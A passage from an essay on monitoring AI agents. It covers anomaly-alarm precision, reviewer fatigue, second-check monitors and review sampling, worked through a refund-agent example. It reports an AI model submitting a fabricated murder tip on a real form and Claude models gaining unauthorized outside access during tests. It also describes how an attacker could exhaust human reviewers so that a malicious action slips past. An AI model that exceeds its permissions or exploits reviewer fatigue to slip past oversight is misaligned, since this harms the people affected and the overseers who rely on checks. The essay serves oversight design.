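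Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Filling in a form is a plausible way to carry out an example task on a web page. This submission was harmful because the form collected evidence about a homicide and the model had made up its answer. Whether the run was statistically unusual depends on what the model did on other pages and on which features describe a run. For example, a count of submitted forms would not distinguish a homicide tip from a newsletter sign-up.

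"Normal" is also hard to define for this task because an agent that works on random pages encounters something new in almost every run. Novelty alone is therefore weak evidence of harm.

### How precision depends on the base rate

Even when harmful runs fall outside the region, most alarms can be false. Suppose the refund agent moves to a larger retailer, where it completes 10,000 runs a day, 10 of them harmful. The base rate π, the share of runs that are harmful, is 0.1%. The detection rate D is 90% and the false-alarm rate F is 1%.

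Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged run is harmful:

P(harmful | alarm) = P(alarm | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(alarm).

The numerator is πD. An alarm can come from a harmful run, with probability πD, or from a harmless one, with probability (1 − π)F, so the denominator is πD + (1 − π)F. The result is the formula for precision from the opening section. Dividing it by the matching expression for harmless runs gives a simpler form in odds:

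precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × (D / F).

Before the alarm, the odds that a run is harmful are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The alarm multiplies these odds by 0.90/0.01 = 90, which makes them 90 to 999. It flags 9 harmful runs and about 100 harmless ones, for a precision of 8%.

For a precision of 50%, the detection rate D must be 999 times the false-alarm rate F. With D at 90%, F must be about 0.09%, or nine false alarms a day. Setting a conformal threshold at that rate requires at least 1,109 calibration runs. Raising D from 90% to 100% while F stays at 1% increases precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, so better detection can't substitute for a lower false-alarm rate.

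| Share of runs that are harmful | Precision at F = 1% | Precision at F = 0.1% | Precision at F = 0.01% | F needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 99% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 90% | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% | 0.009% |

The table holds D at 90%, but a stricter threshold also misses more harmful runs. If the scores of harmful and harmless runs follow Gaussians with equal spread, a detector that catches 90% of harmful runs at F = 1% reaches 50% precision only when F falls to 0.065%, and it then catches 65% of them. Reviewers would get about 13 alarms a day, half of them true, and 3 or 4 harmful runs a day would go undetected.

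All of this assumes premise 4. If half of the harmful runs look ordinary, the alarm flags that half no more often than it flags harmless runs. Overall detection then drops to about 46% and precision to 4.4%. If all of the harmful runs look ordinary, precision equals the base rate, so the alarm is no better than picking runs to review at random.

### What happened in network security

Researchers in network security encountered the base-rate problem long before anyone proposed such alarms for language-model agents. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argues that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's performance more than the detection rate does. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by how reliably it detects intrusions while ignoring how rare intrusions are. An earlier version, Axelsson (1999), concluded that a useful detector needs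 a false-alarm rate on the order of 1 in 100,000, which may be unattainable.

That number depends on what one counts. When a network monitor checks every small event, the base rate of intrusions is extremely low. If one event in 100,000 belongs to an intrusion and the detector catches all of them, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of 50%. The refund operator judges whole runs and assumes that one in 1,000 is harmful, so it can tolerate a false-alarm rate about a hundred times higher. An alarm that checks each of an agent's steps separately would have a lower base rate, closer to the one in Axelsson's network case.

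False alerts remained a problem in practice. *Suppressing false alerts in data security* (Siva Kumar, 2015) describes companies that install a detection system hoping for fast alerts, then find their on-call engineers flooded with false ones.

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why network operators rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite years of research. One reason they give is that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Mistakes are also far more harmful than in applications such as product recommendations, since each false alarm takes an analyst's time and one missed attack can cause serious damage. Normal traffic varies so much that it is hard to learn a stable picture of it, and researchers lack good data for testing.

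Sommer and Paxson also describe a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what an operator needs to know. The detector finds a deviation, and the operator has to work out whether it is an attack or a new but legitimate use of the network. The rows and columns of the refund table differ in the same way.

Alarms may be easier to interpret for agents than for network traffic, which seldom comes with a statement of its purpose. A refund run contains the customer's request in plain language, so a reviewer can often compare what the agent did with what the customer wanted. But the reviewer has to read the run to make this comparison, so the request helps only after an alarm has flagged the run.

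### Reviewers who tire

The calculation so far assumes that a reviewer recognizes every harmful run among the alarms. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines what happens if reviewers get worse as the number of alarms grows. The study uses 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score, and a language model scored the rest. A guard then sent every action above a threshold to a simulated reviewer.

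The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews. After that, the chance of correctly judging a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. A guard that escalates too little lets dangerous actions through itself, while escalating too much tires the reviewer, who then approves more of them. Safety peaked when the guard escalated 64% of actions for C = 10 or 25, and 72% for C = 50. With C = 50, 22% of dangerous actions got through at the peak, compared with 39% when the guard escalated everything.

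These percentages don't carry over to other agents. In Turan's set, 66% of the actions were dangerous, so a good guard would have to escalate about two thirds of all actions. For the refund agent, where one run in 1,000 is harmful, the best escalation rate is far lower. We can estimate it by assuming that the same reviewer, with C = 50, alone reviews all the alarms from the retailer's 10,000 runs a day, that harmful runs come at random times, and that scores follow the same Gaussians as before.

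| False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Harmful runs flagged | Harmful runs the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.5% | 58 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 1% | 109 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| 5% | 509 | 9.8 | 3.0 |

Lowering the threshold from the 0.5% level to the 5% level flags about one more harmful run a day, but the tired reviewer catches about five fewer. The safest threshold flags close to the number of runs the reviewer can check, so adding a second reviewer would change it.

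As Turan acknowledges, the shape of this result follows directly from the assumptions about the reviewer. The fatigue curve's slope and its floor of 20% were chosen, not fitted to data from real people, and the model ignores the mistakes that even a fresh reviewer makes. The results also rest on one person's labels for one small set of actions. The study therefore shows that more escalation can reduce safety, but an operator can't use it to determine how many alarms are too many. The operator could measure that by mixing known harmful runs into the review queue and recording how often reviewers catch them at different times of day.

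Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give reasons to expect some such effect. They review research on automation and describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention. They also cite an old irony of automation, that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they must step in. A reviewer who sees only flagged refunds could forget what ordinary ones look like. Because this is a position paper and much of its evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work, it supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Among other measures, they recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognize fatigue.

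An attacker could tire reviewers on purpose. In Turan's simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. With a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions and a reviewer with C = 25, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the guard escalates only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions. Against the refund agent, an attacker could submit dozens of odd but legitimate requests before the fraudulent one. A limit on alarms per customer would make this harder.

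Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as harmful. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. They agreed moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real reviewers may agree more or less. If a shop's staff disagree about generous refunds, the shop can't measure the precision of its alarms until it defines a bad refund in writing.

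### Ranking alarms by possible harm

A precision of 8% can still justify review. A reviewer finds one harmful run in about every 12 alarms, but would have to read 1,000 runs at random to find one. If a five-minute review costs $4, finding each harmful run costs about $48. That is worth spending to catch a mistaken $600 refund, but not a $20 one.

The operator can sort alarms by expected loss, which is the probability that the run is harmful multiplied by the damage it would do. A flagged $600 refund with a 5% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $30, so it should come before a $15 refund with a 40% chance, whose expected loss is $6. The operator has to estimate the damage from information outside the anomaly score, such as the amount, the permissions the agent used and whether anyone can undo the action.

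Ranking helps with premise 5 because reviewers spend their limited time on the alarms that matter most. It doesn't help with premise 4 if the operator ranks only flagged runs. To catch harm that looks ordinary, the operator can also send some high-stakes runs, such as all refunds above $500, to review without an alarm. Reviewers would then check a refund of that size sent to the wrong card.

Thieves can adapt by keeping each refund small. Thirty refunds of $20 to one card cost as much as a single $600 refund, so the operator should also rank by each card's running total.

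### Adding a cheap second check

A second check can dismiss many false alarms before they reach a person. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, a Claude-based monitor that compares an agent's actions with the user's request flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 4% of benign ones. If it did as well on the retailer's 109 daily alarms, it would send a person about 8 true alarms and 4 false ones, for a precision of 66%. On AgentDrift, the monitor's false-alarm rate was 31%. At that rate, and with the same detection rate as on AgentDojo, it would send 31 false alarms and precision would be 20%.

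The gain from a second check depends on it using different information from the first. A second measure of unusualness would probably flag the office manager's thirty returns again, whereas a check that reads the customer's request could dismiss the alarm. Harmless runs that have already raised one alarm may also be harder to judge than average, so the operator should measure how well the second check performs on flagged runs.

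Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger two-stage search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of and no others of similar or worse severity.

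People would have needed about 770,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts at five minutes each, so a search this wide was possible only because a model did the second check. But the first stage looked for a specific sign and didn't estimate a region of normal behavior. The search found the four known incidents again, which is a limited test because it doesn't show how many unknown incidents both stages would miss. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts with internet access.

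When an intrusion lasts, waiting for another alarm can provide the second check. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly when intruders are rare, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless. Suppose a poisoned memory entry affects a whole series of runs. If two alarms are independent given the cause, each multiplies the odds by 90, and together they raise a probability of 0.1% to 89%. The alarms may not be independent, because a customer with odd but legitimate habits can also trigger several in a row. Waiting also doesn't help when the harm is a single action, such as one refund to the wrong card.

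A second check repairs part of premise 5, but it is not applied to the runs that the first stage accepts. If the operator applied it to all 10,000 runs, it could also catch harm that looks ordinary. However, the normal region would then no longer serve as a filter, and a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 4% would by itself raise 400 false alarms a day.

### Sampling runs for review without stopping them

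If every alarm stops the agent, about 100 customers a day wait for a reviewer even though nothing is wrong. The operator can let most flagged runs finish and use the alarm only to decide which runs people read afterward. A false alarm then takes five minutes of a reviewer's time, and no customer notices.

Suppose reviewers read a random half of the flagged runs and a random 0.5% of the rest. That is about 104 runs a day, roughly as many as reading every alarm. Since the operator knows each run's chance of selection, it can estimate the total number of harmful runs. Each harmful run found among the flagged ones counts as 2, and each one found among the rest counts as 200. On average, the sum of these counts equals the true number of harmful runs, whether or not premise 4 holds.

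With sampling, the operator can test premise 4 instead of assuming it. The random sample finds a harmful run that the alarm missed about once every 200 days if the alarm misses only one a day, and about once every 37 days if half of the harmful runs look ordinary. After several months, the operator could tell which is the case. The drawback is that reviewers find only 4 or 5 of the 9 flagged harmful runs each day.

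Reading runs after they finish also can't prevent harm that is immediate and irreversible. In the Philadelphia case, the delay was 72 days. Claude submitted the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28. US authorities criticized the company for taking two months to report the incident (*The Straits Times*, "Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police", 2026).

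The operator can therefore reserve stops for irreversible actions and for alarms tied to a particular harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such alarm, a classifier meant to detect models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An overseer can more easily justify this stop because there is a specific suspected harm, whereas an agent might leave the normal region only because a customer asked for something new.

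### Narrowing the agent's task

The operator can also change the agent's job so that normal behavior varies less. In the earlier example, refunds had a median of $50 and their logarithm had a standard deviation of 1, so a region holding 95% of them reached $355 and included a $300 refund for a $50 item. If a separate agent handles only kitchen goods, and those refunds have the same median but a logarithm with a standard deviation of 0.3, the region runs from about $28 to $90. The same $300 refund now raises the alarm, and the false-alarm rate does not increase.

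Narrowing can also make simple checks useful. The check for external recipients failed in Leong's test because the business had good reasons to email outsiders. For an agent that writes only to colleagues, an external address would be unusual and probably worth reviewing.

The operator can often make the harmful action impossible. The refund tool could return money only to the card that paid for the order, so no detector would have to recognize a refund to the wrong card. An enforced ban on submitting forms would have prevented the false murder tip, whether or not the run was unusual. Such limits belong in the tools, because a model may misread or work around an instruction.

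Of the four remedies, narrowing the agent's scope supports premise 4 most, because it makes some ordinary-looking harm unusual and prevents other harm altogether. It also supports premise 5 if fewer legitimate requests look strange. But it returns work to people. If the agent no longer handles exchanges, which made up 30% of requests in an earlier example, staff have to process 3,000 a day by hand, many times the number of alarms. Narrowing is also less available for general-purpose agents in open environments, some of which are useful because their work is open-ended. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats these agents separately from those with a locked-down operating scope.

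A narrower task can even make the alarm look worse. If a restriction on cards prevents 8 of the retailer's 10 harmful runs a day and the alarm otherwise works as before, precision falls from 8% to under 2%, because nearly all the false alarms remain. The shop is much safer, but its reviewers now open more than fifty flagged runs for each harmful one they find. The operator should then keep the restriction and either raise the threshold or review fewer alarms.
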